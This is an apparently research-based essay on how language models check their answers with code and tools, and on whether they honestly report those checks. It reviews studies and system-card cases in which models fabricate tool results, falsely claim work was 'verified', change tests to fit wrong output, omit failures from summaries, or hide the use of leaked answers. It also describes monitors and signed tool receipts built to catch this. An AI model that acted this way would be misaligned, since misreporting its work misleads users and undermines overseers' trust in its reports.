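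Another possible reason is that the weaker models had help from the models that translated their solutions into code. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, translated the solutions for seven of the eight problem sets, and GPT-4o translated those for the harder MATH problems. Phi-3-mini alone solves about 86% of GSM8K problems, far more than Llama-2-7B does. A capable translator might correct a faulty solution while turning it into code, and the filter would then favour solutions that agree with the stronger model. In that case, part of the gains would come from the translator's knowledge rather than from running the code.

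On the seven easier sets, only Phi-3-mini translated its own solutions. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.2% to 93.1%. This result is inconclusive because the model had little room to improve, and Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B gained about as much from a similar starting point with Phi-3-mini's help. A clearer test would have each of the weaker models translate its own solutions.

The small models would probably have struggled to solve the problems with programs alone. Qwen2-7B's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.3% to 63.6% when it wrote a program instead of reasoning in text. For such models, a program is no more trustworthy than a written solution. The filter relies on the program and the written solution agreeing, which is less likely to happen by chance when the written solution contains an arithmetic error.

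Toh and colleagues measured only the accuracy of answers and did not count fabricated checks. But if a solution in PROVE included a false claim that code had been run, that claim would not count as a check, because the framework runs its own program for every solution and compares the output with the solution's answer.

### Checks that small models can't do alone

Small models can fail even at checks that look trivial. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked two Llama models to verify sums and differences of three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the stated results were right, and the rest were wrong by at most 5%. The 3-billion-parameter model was accurate however many numbers there were, but the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped sharply as the calculations got longer. Letting the smaller model write and run a program to make the comparison removed most of this drop.

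Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a small model has too little capacity to store the arithmetic facts it needs for such checks. They expect the same difficulty with factual claims, where the model may never have learned the fact or may have learned an outdated version. In both cases, an outside tool can supply what the model can't recall, so the model only has to use the tool properly.

Their method, also called T1, has two stages. The small model writes up to 64 solutions to a problem. In the tool stage, it writes a program for each solution that prints True or False, and solutions with False drop out. In the reward-model stage, a trained verifier scores the rest. Formally, a solution *y* to a problem *x* receives

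*f*(*x*, *y*) × *r*(*x*, *y*),

where *f* is 1 if the solution passes the tool stage and 0 if it fails, and *r* is the verifier's score. In the experiments, the software adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

The program can catch a wrong product or sum, while the verifier judges whether the solution makes sense as a whole. Kang and colleagues used either a process verifier or a generative verifier, which writes an analysis before its verdict. They trained the small model that writes the checking programs on examples from GPT-4o-mini, so its skill came partly from a larger model.

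For factual questions, the tool searches Wikipedia abstracts and retrieves three passages. The small model then judges whether they contradict any statement in the solution. Its instructions are to treat a statement as correct if the passages neither confirm nor contradict it, so a false claim passes whenever the search finds nothing relevant. Even when the search succeeds, the check depends on the model reading the evidence correctly.

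These methods divide the five parts of a check differently:

| Part | Code-based self-verification | PROVE | T1, mathematics | T1, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property tested | The model's choice | Whether a translated program gives the same answer | The small model's choice, in code | Whether the passages contradict the solution |
| Running of the test | Interpreter | Interpreter | Interpreter | Search software, then the small model |
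| Result returned | Program output | Program output | True or False, printed by the program | Passages from Wikipedia |
| Verdict | The model | A fixed comparison | The printed word | The small model |
| Report to the user | The model | Not needed for the vote | Not needed for the vote | Not needed for the vote |

One of Kang and colleagues' two theoretical arguments for the tool stage concerns memory. They consider a model that must decide whether *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* can each take *M* values. If the model has to learn every case from examples, the amount it must store grows at least in proportion to *M*³, whereas with a tool it doesn't have to store any of the cases.

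Both halves of this argument depend on strong assumptions. The lower bound treats addition as a table of separate facts, but a model that had learned to add digit by digit would not need the table. The result for tools assumes that the model and its tool together always give the right verdict. This requires the model to write a correct program every time, which a small model might fail to do.

The other argument concerns the choice among many solutions. Suppose that half of a model's solutions are right. A verifier accepts a right solution with probability *q* and rejects a wrong one with probability *p*, and the software picks at random among those accepted. As the number of solutions grows, the probability of picking a right one approaches

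*q* / (*q* + 1 − *p*).

With *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.6, this is about 67%. If a tool raises *p* to 0.9 and leaves *q* unchanged, the figure rises to 89%. Kang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a higher *p* always helps when there are two or more solutions.

Their proof keeps *q* fixed, which assumes that the tool never rejects a right solution that the verifier would have accepted. A real filter sometimes will, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that T1 can't recover a correct solution once the tool has rejected it. The same formula suggests that such a filter can still help. If it passes a share *s* of the right solutions and a share *t* of the wrong ones, independently of the verifier, the limit becomes *sq* / (*sq* + *t*(1 − *p*)), which is an improvement whenever *s* is larger than *t*. In the example, a filter that passed 70% of the right solutions and 35% of the wrong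 ones would raise the probability from 67% to 80%.

The tool stage improved answer selection for all three small models tested on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. With a process verifier and the tool stage, Llama-3.2-1B outperformed Llama-3.1-8B, a model about eight times its size. However, the larger model gave only one answer to each problem, while the small model's answer was selected from as many as 64. In a fairer comparison between generative verifiers of different sizes, a 1-billion-parameter verifier with the tool stage did better than an 8-billion-parameter verifier without it.

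The tool stage also added little computation. An average solution took 574 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and the generative verifier used 4,431 to check it. Writing the program added only 611. The advantage remained after Kang and colleagues adjusted for this extra computation. T1 also did better than their version of an earlier method, Themis, in which a single verifier runs code in the middle of its analysis.

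These results concern the accuracy of answers, except for the arithmetic test, which measured verdicts. Kang and colleagues did not count fabricated checks. On mathematical problems, the small model cannot misquote its program's result, because the printed True or False is used directly in the selection. But the model still writes the program, and a program that printed True without testing anything would let every solution through.

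The gains were smaller on GSM8K, where the verifiers already worked well. On MATH500, the tool stage helped Llama-3.2-1B most on medium-difficulty problems and in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. Its accuracy fell slightly on the hardest problems and also fell in geometry, where GPT-4 Code Interpreter had gained almost nothing overall from checking its answers with code. A program can only test what the model can express in code, and calculation may not be what makes these problems hard.

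## When does a passing program prove little?

A program can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Suppose the model that answered 53 checks its count with this code:

```python
threes = 0
fives = 0
for n in range(1, 101):
    if n % 3 == 0:
        threes += 1
    if n % 5 == 0:
        fives += 1
print(threes + fives)
```

The harness actually runs the program and returns 53, but the program adds the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5. This counts multiples of 15 twice, which is the same error the model made, so the check agrees with the model's wrong answer.

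A reader who inspects the log will find that the program really ran and that its result matched the answer, and may trust the answer more than if the model had never checked it. The added trust is justified only if right answers pass the test more often than wrong ones.

### Tests that inherit the mistake

A model usually writes its test after its answer, with the answer still in its context. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to programming tasks. They kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong outputs, then had the models write tests with or without the faulty code in view. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

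Both percentages are low partly because the researchers chose, for each task, the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, which made the faults hard to find. The gap between the two percentages is therefore more informative than either one, though even the tests written first missed three quarters of these faults.

Test generators for existing software often assume that the code is correct, so they repair or discard any test that fails. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined what happens when that assumption is false, using 145 proposed code changes and 60,780 deliberately inserted faults. The generated tests revealed 2.4–4.8% of the faults and treated 8.4–16.9% as required behaviour.

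Hiding the code from a model that writes tests doesn't make the tests fully independent, because a model that misread the request once may misread it again. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from the specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs that attempted the same task. Claude Fable 5's suites passed the correct program 55.9% of the time but failed only 13.0% of the wrong ones, so a wrong program was more likely to pass than the correct one. GLM-5.2's suites were more useful, passing the correct program 42.2% of the time and failing 83.5% of the wrong ones. These comparisons are rough because the wrong programs came from only 7 to 20 software projects per model, but they show that a test suite can also reject good code.

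A passing test is stronger evidence when it covers the right part of the program. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing self-test in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on software repairs. The repair passed the benchmark's hidden tests 72% of the time when the model had run the file or module that holds those tests, and 60% of the time when it had run other tests from the project or only a script of its own. Even after the most relevant tests, 28% of the passes were misleading.

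Tests can also miss faults in the model's earlier work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages, each building on the agent's own code. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents' tests rarely covered earlier stages.

### Six weaknesses in finite-element checks

The most detailed account of why self-checks miss errors comes from engineering. Finite-element programs calculate how a structure responds to forces by dividing it into small elements. They can produce plausible numbers while solving the wrong equations.

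Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 17 finite-element tasks to six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 1,020 trials. The researchers compared the submitted programs with reference implementations on fixed inputs, then studied all 249 completed trials in which the program failed this comparison.

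Three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) independently labelled the weaknesses in each trial's self-checks. Each model received the task, the trial record, the submitted and reference programs, and the evaluation results. Their labels matched exactly in 104 cases. A fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the other 145 and was instructed to reassess the evidence rather than follow the majority.

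A trial could receive several labels, so the counts add up to more than 249.

| Weakness | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little coverage | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a regular cube. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Reliance on generic checks | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took general properties, such as a symmetric stiffness matrix, as proof that its formulas were right. |
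| Shared error or assumption | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in its program and in its expected results. |
| Changing the test to fit the result | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| Untested late change | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new version untested. |
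| Assertions too weak to fail | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an output of zero would have passed. |

The two most common weaknesses, testing too few situations and checking the results too loosely, occurred together in 137 trials. Shared errors differ in that more tests of the same kind would not help, because every expected value would contain the same mistake. This category also includes assumptions that the program and its reference calculation shared and the model never validated.

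In the 30 trials where the model changed a test or its interpretation, the check had exposed a discrepancy, but the verdict was wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that write tests as they program, also found this kind of problem to be fairly rare. Changing correct code to fit a wrong test, or dropping a valid test to fit wrong code, accounted for less than 10% of failures. In most failures, the program passed the agent's own tests but failed tests the agent had not seen.

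The harness contributed to the untested late changes. Fourteen of the 15 occurred in SimpleAgent, which accepts a submission if the latest run ended without an error but does not check that the submitted program is the one that ran. In these cases, the passing result in the log came from a real run of an earlier version.

The final labels deserve some caution because language models assigned them, although the researchers read more than 20 trials while drawing up the categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement among the three initial judges was 0.73 for shared errors and between 0.55 and 0.88 for the other weaknesses.

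Hamdi and colleagues analysed only failed trials, so their percentages can't show how often self-checks fail overall. A successful trial may have had equally narrow tests but no error for them to miss. Of the 1,020 trials, 94 ended without a submission, and 249 of the remaining 926 (about 27%) failed. That figure measures the accuracy of answers. The study did not count fabricated checks, though all 249 failed trials contained some observable check.

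### A search in place of a proof

Even a correct program can test less than the answer claims. Gemini-2.5-Flash tried to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It used a program to test each starting number up to a limit. The program found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

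These are the right sets, but a search up to a limit cannot rule out a larger one. A program could prove that there are no others by solving 45 equations, one for each combination of the 15 ways to form the pairs and the three choices for the pair that stands alone. Each equation is quadratic in the starting number, so it has at most two solutions.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) give this example in *From Proof to Program*. They call this habit "tool-induced myopia" because the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. They collected 1,679 competition problems that GPT-5 classified as ones where Python code helps but is not sufficient, and compared seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 of them.

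To judge the reasoning separately from the answer, they used only solutions with a correct final answer and applied three measures:

- GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without code, in random order, and scored them for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. The solution with the lower error score won.
- GPT-5 also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing.
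- A trained process verifier scored the individual steps.

The table shows final-answer accuracy and the results of the paired comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Comparisons won without code | Comparisons won with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
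| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% | 47.6% |

GPT-5 fits the claim that code improves answers while weakening the reasoning, but the two models that gained the most accuracy did not lose the comparisons. One of them, o4-mini, had the largest gain, 19.3 points, and its solutions with code did slightly better in the comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini had the largest loss in the comparisons, but its accuracy also fell.

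The other measures support the claim more consistently. With code, the average share of reference steps missing from solutions rose from 46.2% to 48.8%, and the process verifier's score fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. Both measures also worsened for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. But even without code, solutions lacked almost half of the reference steps, perhaps because a valid solution can take a different route.

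Reasoning scores generally got worse as the number of tool calls rose. The calls may not have caused the decline, since harder problems may lead a model to run more code. The researchers also read ten especially suspicious solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Because these solutions were chosen for being suspicious, that figure does not estimate the rate among ordinary solutions.

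Their proposed remedy is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred kind more likely. They created the preferred responses by telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. GPT-4.1 then created the rejected responses by rewriting part of each solution to rely on tool output and skip steps. Both versions kept the same intermediate and final results, so the training favoured a fuller derivation rather than a different answer.

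After training, GPT-4.1's accuracy with code went from 27.0% to 27.6%, a rise small enough to be chance. Its solutions beat those of the untrained version in 58.2% of comparisons, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. However, the process verifier's score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%. The trained model evidently writes out more of the argument, which gives a reader more to inspect, but its individual steps may be no sounder. These results rest on the assumption that every tool call really ran, so they don't cover fabricated checks.

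### Making a check more independent

One way to avoid a shared error is to use a method in which that error can't occur, like the earlier loop that tested each integer once.

Edge cases can expose an error if they include an input that triggers it. With an upper limit of 14, the faulty counting program correctly returns 6, because no positive integer up to 14 is a multiple of both 3 and 5. With a limit of 15, it returns 8, although the list 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 has only seven members. A model that tested only limits below 15 would miss the error.

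Another test is to change the input in a way that has a known effect on the answer, even if the answer itself is unknown. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. If the counting question asked for multiples of 3 or 6 instead of 3 or 5, the answer would be 33, because every multiple of 6 is already a multiple of 3. The faulty program returns 33 + 16 = 49. Raising the limit from 100 to 115 should add 7 to the count, but the program adds 8.

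Not every such test would catch the error. For example, swapping 3 and 5 in the question should leave the answer unchanged, and the faulty program passes that test. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) recommends checking such general properties instead of specific expected outputs, arguing that checking a solution is often much easier than producing it. This avoids copying a mistaken expected value, but the 175 finite-element trials that relied on generic checks show how many errors these checks can still miss.

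Hamdi and colleagues tried to make testing independent by assigning it to a second model. The tester wrote its tests from the specification and could run the compiled program but not read its source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next, described any failures to the coder, and decided when to submit.

In one trial, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that matched a known solution almost exactly, but GPT-6 Astra, the tester, found errors when it tried other loads and meshes. One test moved the object's whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved the interior point equally. The point moved incorrectly, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. The corrected program passed the independent evaluation.

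When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, 92.9% of the submitted programs were correct. When each model wrote programs alone in a single pass, without running them, 82.4% of Astra's and 87.1% of Fable's were correct. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of a separate tester, because neither model worked alone with code execution. Some of the gain may come from running code and having more chances to revise.

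### Testing a trace on a changed question

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) applies metamorphic testing to a model's reasoning trace. The method turns the calculations in the trace into a program, changes one number in the question, and runs the program to predict the new answer. The model then answers the changed question from scratch. The probe supports the trace if the model's answer matches the prediction and refutes the trace otherwise. The method needs no reference answer or separate judge.

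One GSM8K problem concerns ducks that lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, calculated 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but the multiplication by 3 makes no sense. As a program, the trace reads

income = price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked).

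If the price rises to $5, this program predicts 205, but the model answered 450. With 32 eggs instead of 16, the program predicts 178, but the model answered 72. Both probes therefore refuted the trace. Both of the model's new answers were wrong (the correct values are 45 and 50), but they showed that it did not consistently follow the procedure it had written down.

Checking only the arithmetic would have missed this error and many like it. In a sample of 1,068 wrong traces, 67.1% contained no equation that Hegde's software could identify as false.

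The probe found a suitable number to change in 937 of 1,319 test questions. For 847 of these, the software could also read a final answer from the original trace:

| Original answer | Supported | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 146 | 122 | 268 |
| Wrong | 95 | 484 | 579 |

Supported traces were correct 60.6% of the time, almost double the 31.6% rate across all 847 traces. Refutation is weaker evidence. The probe refuted 83.6% of the wrong traces but also 45.5% of the correct ones, largely because the model often failed the changed question. Counting supported traces as correct and refuted ones as wrong gives an accuracy of about 74%, compared with 68% for calling every trace wrong.

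These better verdicts hardly improved the answers. A separate detector that examined only the traces selected 540 questions for a second attempt. The second attempts corrected 58 wrong answers but changed 50 right answers to wrong ones.

As with the prompted reviews of 2023, the retries spoiled enough right answers to cancel most of the gain. They repaired only 12.3% of the wrong answers selected but spoiled 74.6% of the right ones, so at least 85.9% of the selected answers had to be wrong for the retries to increase the number of correct answers, and 87.6% were. Using the probe to choose between the first and second answers raised the total from 367 correct answers to 382, an increase that could be due to chance. Hegde estimates that even with a perfect detector, the same number of retries would have added only about 66 correct answers.

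The probe mainly misses errors that the model repeats. In the counting example, suppose the upper limit changes from 100 to 200. The faulty program predicts 66 + 40 = 106. If the model again fails to subtract the overlap, it also answers 106, and the probe supports the trace, although the correct answer is 93. Unlike an ordinary metamorphic test, the probe takes its expected result from the trace, so it tests whether the model is consistent rather than whether its procedure is right. A wrong trace can therefore pass, as 95 did in Hegde's experiment.

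The probe also can't test proofs without numbers, traces that the software can't turn into a program, or questions in which no number can safely change. Hegde studied only one model on one set of problems. A stronger model would probably cause fewer false refutations because it would answer more of the changed questions correctly. But if its remaining mistakes were more systematic, the probe would support more of its wrong traces.

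## Does the model report truthfully what its tools returned?

The model writes the report, so the report can be false even when a well-chosen program has run. In the counting example, the harness might return 47 and the model might tell the user that the script confirmed 53. The model might also state a result from a call that never went through, or describe a quick syntax check as a full test.

### Calls that never ran

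Gurram had 13 agents handle requests about weather, calendars, patient records and a shop, using simulated tools. To call a tool, a model wrote a plain-text line marked "Action" with the tool's name and arguments. The harness then ran the tool and added its output to the text. The model ended the episode with a line marked "Final Answer".

Every simulator except the calendar always returns the same output for the same arguments, so Gurram's validator can recompute what the right call would have returned. The validator disagreed with the majority of the human annotators in 18 cases. The recomputed outputs supported the validator in 16 of these and left the other two unclear.

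Gurram counted fabrication with a separate, conservative rule. It flags a response only if no tool returned anything and the answer still states a result or an action that had to come from a tool. Refusals, placeholders and statements of intent don't count. GPT-4.1-mini also judged the responses in which the model made no tool call.

| Model | Responses with a tool call | Fabricated, by the rule | Fabricated, by GPT-4.1-mini |
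|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.0% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 88.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
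| GPT-4.1-nano | 99.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini also flagged about 96% of the cases that the rule flagged, but the rule flagged only 66–73% of the cases that GPT-4.1-mini did. The rule's rates are therefore probably too low. Gurram treats the comparison as provisional because no human has labelled these responses. The figures for Hermes and the Qwen models are also harder to check because only their final answers and step counts remain.

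The cause was largely how the harness handled responses. The nine proprietary models made no tool call in 469 of 1,350 responses, and in 462 of those the model had written an action and a final answer in the same piece of text. The harness did not stop the model after the action, and its parser gave priority to the final answer, so the tool never ran. In the counting example, the model would write its program and add "the script returned 53", and the user would see that sentence although the program had never run.

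A different interface can change this behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of responses here, but in 93.5% with native function calling, where calls have a dedicated format instead of being part of the text.

The harness doesn't fully explain the invented results, though, because models differed in what they wrote when no call ran. With GPT-4.1-mini classifying the responses, 28 of its own 30 responses without a call contained an invented result, compared with 29 of GPT-4o-mini's 120.

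Gurram also checked whether simulating the tools caused the fabrications. Four OpenAI models did 80 other tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. That difference is within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance, although GPT-4.1's rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. The pilot's definition of fabrication is looser than the rule's, because a model can confidently answer from memory without claiming to have used a tool. Some of these responses may therefore not be fabrications.

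Gurram tested a monitor that did little to help. It withheld an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld about a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding as many answers at random would have lowered that share to 37.1%, because a withheld answer can't count as wrong.

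Those figures come from scoring the answers with a crude word match. By the validator's scoring, GPT-4o-mini got 100 of the 186 withheld tasks wrong in a separate run without the monitor, fewer than the 130 or so expected if the tasks had been picked at random. These results concern answer accuracy. The monitor can't detect a result the model invented without calling a tool, because there is no tool output to compare the answer with.

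All 13 models are old by current standards, and the rates apply to a single harness that did not show the models which parameters each tool expected. When Gurram supplied this information, GPT-4o-mini's answer accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Gurram has also withdrawn two claims made in earlier versions of the preprint: that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools, and that an error passed from one stage to the next with a probability of about 0.62. The finding about the 462 responses is more reliable than the rates because it comes directly from the logs.

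### Tools that return too little

A model can also make the call properly and get nothing useful back. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tests this case with questions that require exact values only a tool could supply. A judge that could see the tool's unusable response sorted the replies into honest reports, unfaithful refusals, hedged answers and fabrications.

Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced dishonest replies about tenfold, and the same sentence worked in three other agent harnesses. Many of these fabrications are therefore easy to prevent. But the model still writes the reply, so an instruction makes honesty more likely without guaranteeing it.

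Partial results are harder for agents to handle than obvious failures. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the most harmful faults returned a plausible fragment, which agents usually accepted. DeepSeek fabricated least overall, but still did so in 27.2% of runs where a tool only partly succeeded. When a tool denied permission, agents could rarely finish the task, but they usually reported that they hadn't.

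Most fabricated answers came from runs in which the agent retried the failed call at most once. Agents that kept retrying usually reported honestly in the end. When a tool returned partial results, the agent repeated the call in only 55 of 609 runs, too few to show whether repeating it helps.

The same paper describes a monitor that compares answers with tool outputs. It can catch an answer that contradicts an output, but it largely misses fabrications based on incomplete data, because these match what the agent received. For example, if a test program's output breaks off after the first hundred tests, all of which passed, a report that every test passed would not contradict the log.

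### Summaries of work that failed

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a test of whether a model volunteers bad news. The model receives a transcript of coding work, presented as its own, with visible failures such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody approved. It then has to write a status report or describe the change for reviewers. Some requests are neutral and others include congratulations on a great job, but the model is never asked directly about problems.

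Anthropic took the transcripts from training runs in which the original model had misled the user in its summary, so they are harder than average. A summary counts as dishonest if it omits the failures.

According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 (May 2026), that model failed to mention important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. That is a reduction by a factor of about 7.5, though the card calls it fivefold. According to the June card, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but was still much more honest than the other Claude models tested. It also trailed Opus 4.8 on the prompts that call for an unavailable tool.

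According to the June card, previous Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. This can't be true of all of them if Mythos Preview's rate was 27.6%. The statement may refer only to older models, or Anthropic may have changed the set of transcripts between the two cards.

The large improvement in Opus 4.8 is probably real, but these percentages include more than fabricated checks. A summary that omits an unapproved design decision also counts as a failure, even if it describes every test accurately. The transcripts are shorter than those in which Anthropic sees this problem in practice, and they contain work done by other models. A model might report its own work more or less truthfully.

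In another test in the June card, Claude models solved problems on Anthropic's internal systems, where they could come across leaked answers, and Anthropic checked whether they disclosed this. Calling the use of leaked information "cheating" made every model less likely to mention it in its final explanation. Even when instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one. In the vast majority of cases, though, the models admitted it when asked in a follow-up message.

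### Claimed checks in everyday work

The two cards also describe cases from Anthropic's offices. For the June card, Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 for clear mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 16 of them (1.8%), Mythos 5 reported work as done or verified when it was not. In 41 it stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 3 it invented details.

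These counts are rough at best. The 16 cases include false claims that work was finished as well as false claims that it had been checked, and Claude may have missed subtler ones. Many of the 886 uses may also have involved no claim of verification, which would make the rate of false claims higher among those that did.

In one case, Mythos 5 changed a revenue-reporting workflow and falsely told the user that it was "verified end-to-end". It had checked the structure and data types and simulated the permissions, but it had not run the workflow, even though doing so was part of its task. The user ran the workflow immediately, and it failed.

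In another case, the model was helping to look for bugs in a system for storing passwords and other credentials. It opened a session to test whether the system could confuse two credentials with the same name, but did nothing in that session. It then wrote in its report that which credential the system would use was "indeterminate". When the user questioned this, the model checked the session and found no activity.

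A model can also overstate what a real check covered. While monitoring a new software release, Mythos 5 reported "no error signal at all", but it had searched for only one type of error, and about 77,000 errors of another type had accumulated. In a separate session, it described a code change as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed after that run.

The May card has similar examples from Opus 4.8. The model repeatedly told a user that it was watching several pending code changes for failures. At various times, the helper program that was supposed to do this had never started, had already stopped, or was reading the wrong source. The user kept finding the failures first. After one correction, the model saved a rule about monitoring properly, then broke it several times.

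In the other example, a researcher asked which model had produced a set of transcripts. Opus 4.8 sent a subagent, a second copy of itself, to find out. The subagent could not trace the transcripts to their source and guessed Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 reported this guess as fact and added "I verified this myself", though it had checked only side details. The right answer was Haiku 4.5, which Opus 4.8 had given at the start.

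Most of these cases come from lists of examples that show where the models fall short of human researchers, and Anthropic chose the examples in the June card partly for their severity. The code change "verified by tonight's run" comes instead from a set of sessions meant to represent employees' typical experience. The cases show that recent models with working tools still fabricate checks.

### Stopping at the call and recording it

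The simplest safeguard against the problem in Gurram's 462 responses is for the harness to stop the model as soon as it writes a tool call, run the tool, and only then let the model continue. Gurram suggests doing this with native function calling or a stop sequence, which is text that halts generation. The harness could also reject any final answer that follows an action it has not run. Neither measure prevents a model from claiming to have made a call it never wrote, or from misreporting a tool's output.

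Catching such claims requires a log that the model can't write to. An agent that can edit files could alter a log in its own working folder. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) puts a separate program between the agent and its tools, and that program signs a record of every call and response. The records show whether the program rejected a call before execution or the call ran and failed, two outcomes that an agent might describe in the same words.

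The design also compares the agent's reply with the records before showing the reply to the user. If the agent says it took an action that changes something, such as deleting a file or booking a flight, there must be a matching record from the current turn. As described, this rule would not cover most fabricated checks, because running a test doesn't usually change anything.

Software can also fill in the results itself. For example, the harness might copy the number of passed tests from the test program into the report, leaving the model to write only the explanation. The model then can't alter the number, though it can still describe it misleadingly.

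*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system called NabaOS. For each tool call, the harness creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts from the output, such as the sender of an email. The receipt also contains hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data change. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one.

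The model then writes its reply and labels each claim by its source, such as direct tool output, an inference, or a search that found nothing. For claims based on tool output, it also cites the receipt. Software checks the claims against the receipts, so a reply that mentions five emails fails if the receipt records three. If the model omits the labels, the system treats the whole reply as unsupported. Claude provided labels about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%.

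The signature formula printed in the paper covers the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the number of results and the extracted facts, although according to the text, changing the number of results would invalidate the signature. Those two fields would be protected only if someone kept the original output and extracted them again.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error.

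| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The first row shows the detection rate for fabricated calls, and most of the others show rates for misreported results. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but each type of error had the same number of cases, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%. The 94.2% rate for fabricated calls is also surprisingly low, because the inserted errors cited call identifiers that did not exist, and looking them up should have caught all of them.

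The system also wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses, and if fabrication is rare, these false alarms could outnumber the real detections. Suppose 1 response in 100 invents a tool call and the rest are correct. Among 10,000 responses, the system would catch about 94 of the 100 invented calls and wrongly flag about 396 correct responses, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be justified. The detection rates also may not hold for errors that models make on their own, because the errors in the test were artificial.

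### What a log proves

Suppose a model reports that it ran a script and got 47. Even with a complete, unaltered log, a user can answer only some of the questions they might have.

| Question | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Did a program run? | Yes or no |
| Which program? | The exact code, if the log stores it; with only a hash, someone needs a copy to compare |
| What did it return? | The exact output, or a hash of it |
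| Is that the version the user received? | Only if the log identifies the version of both |
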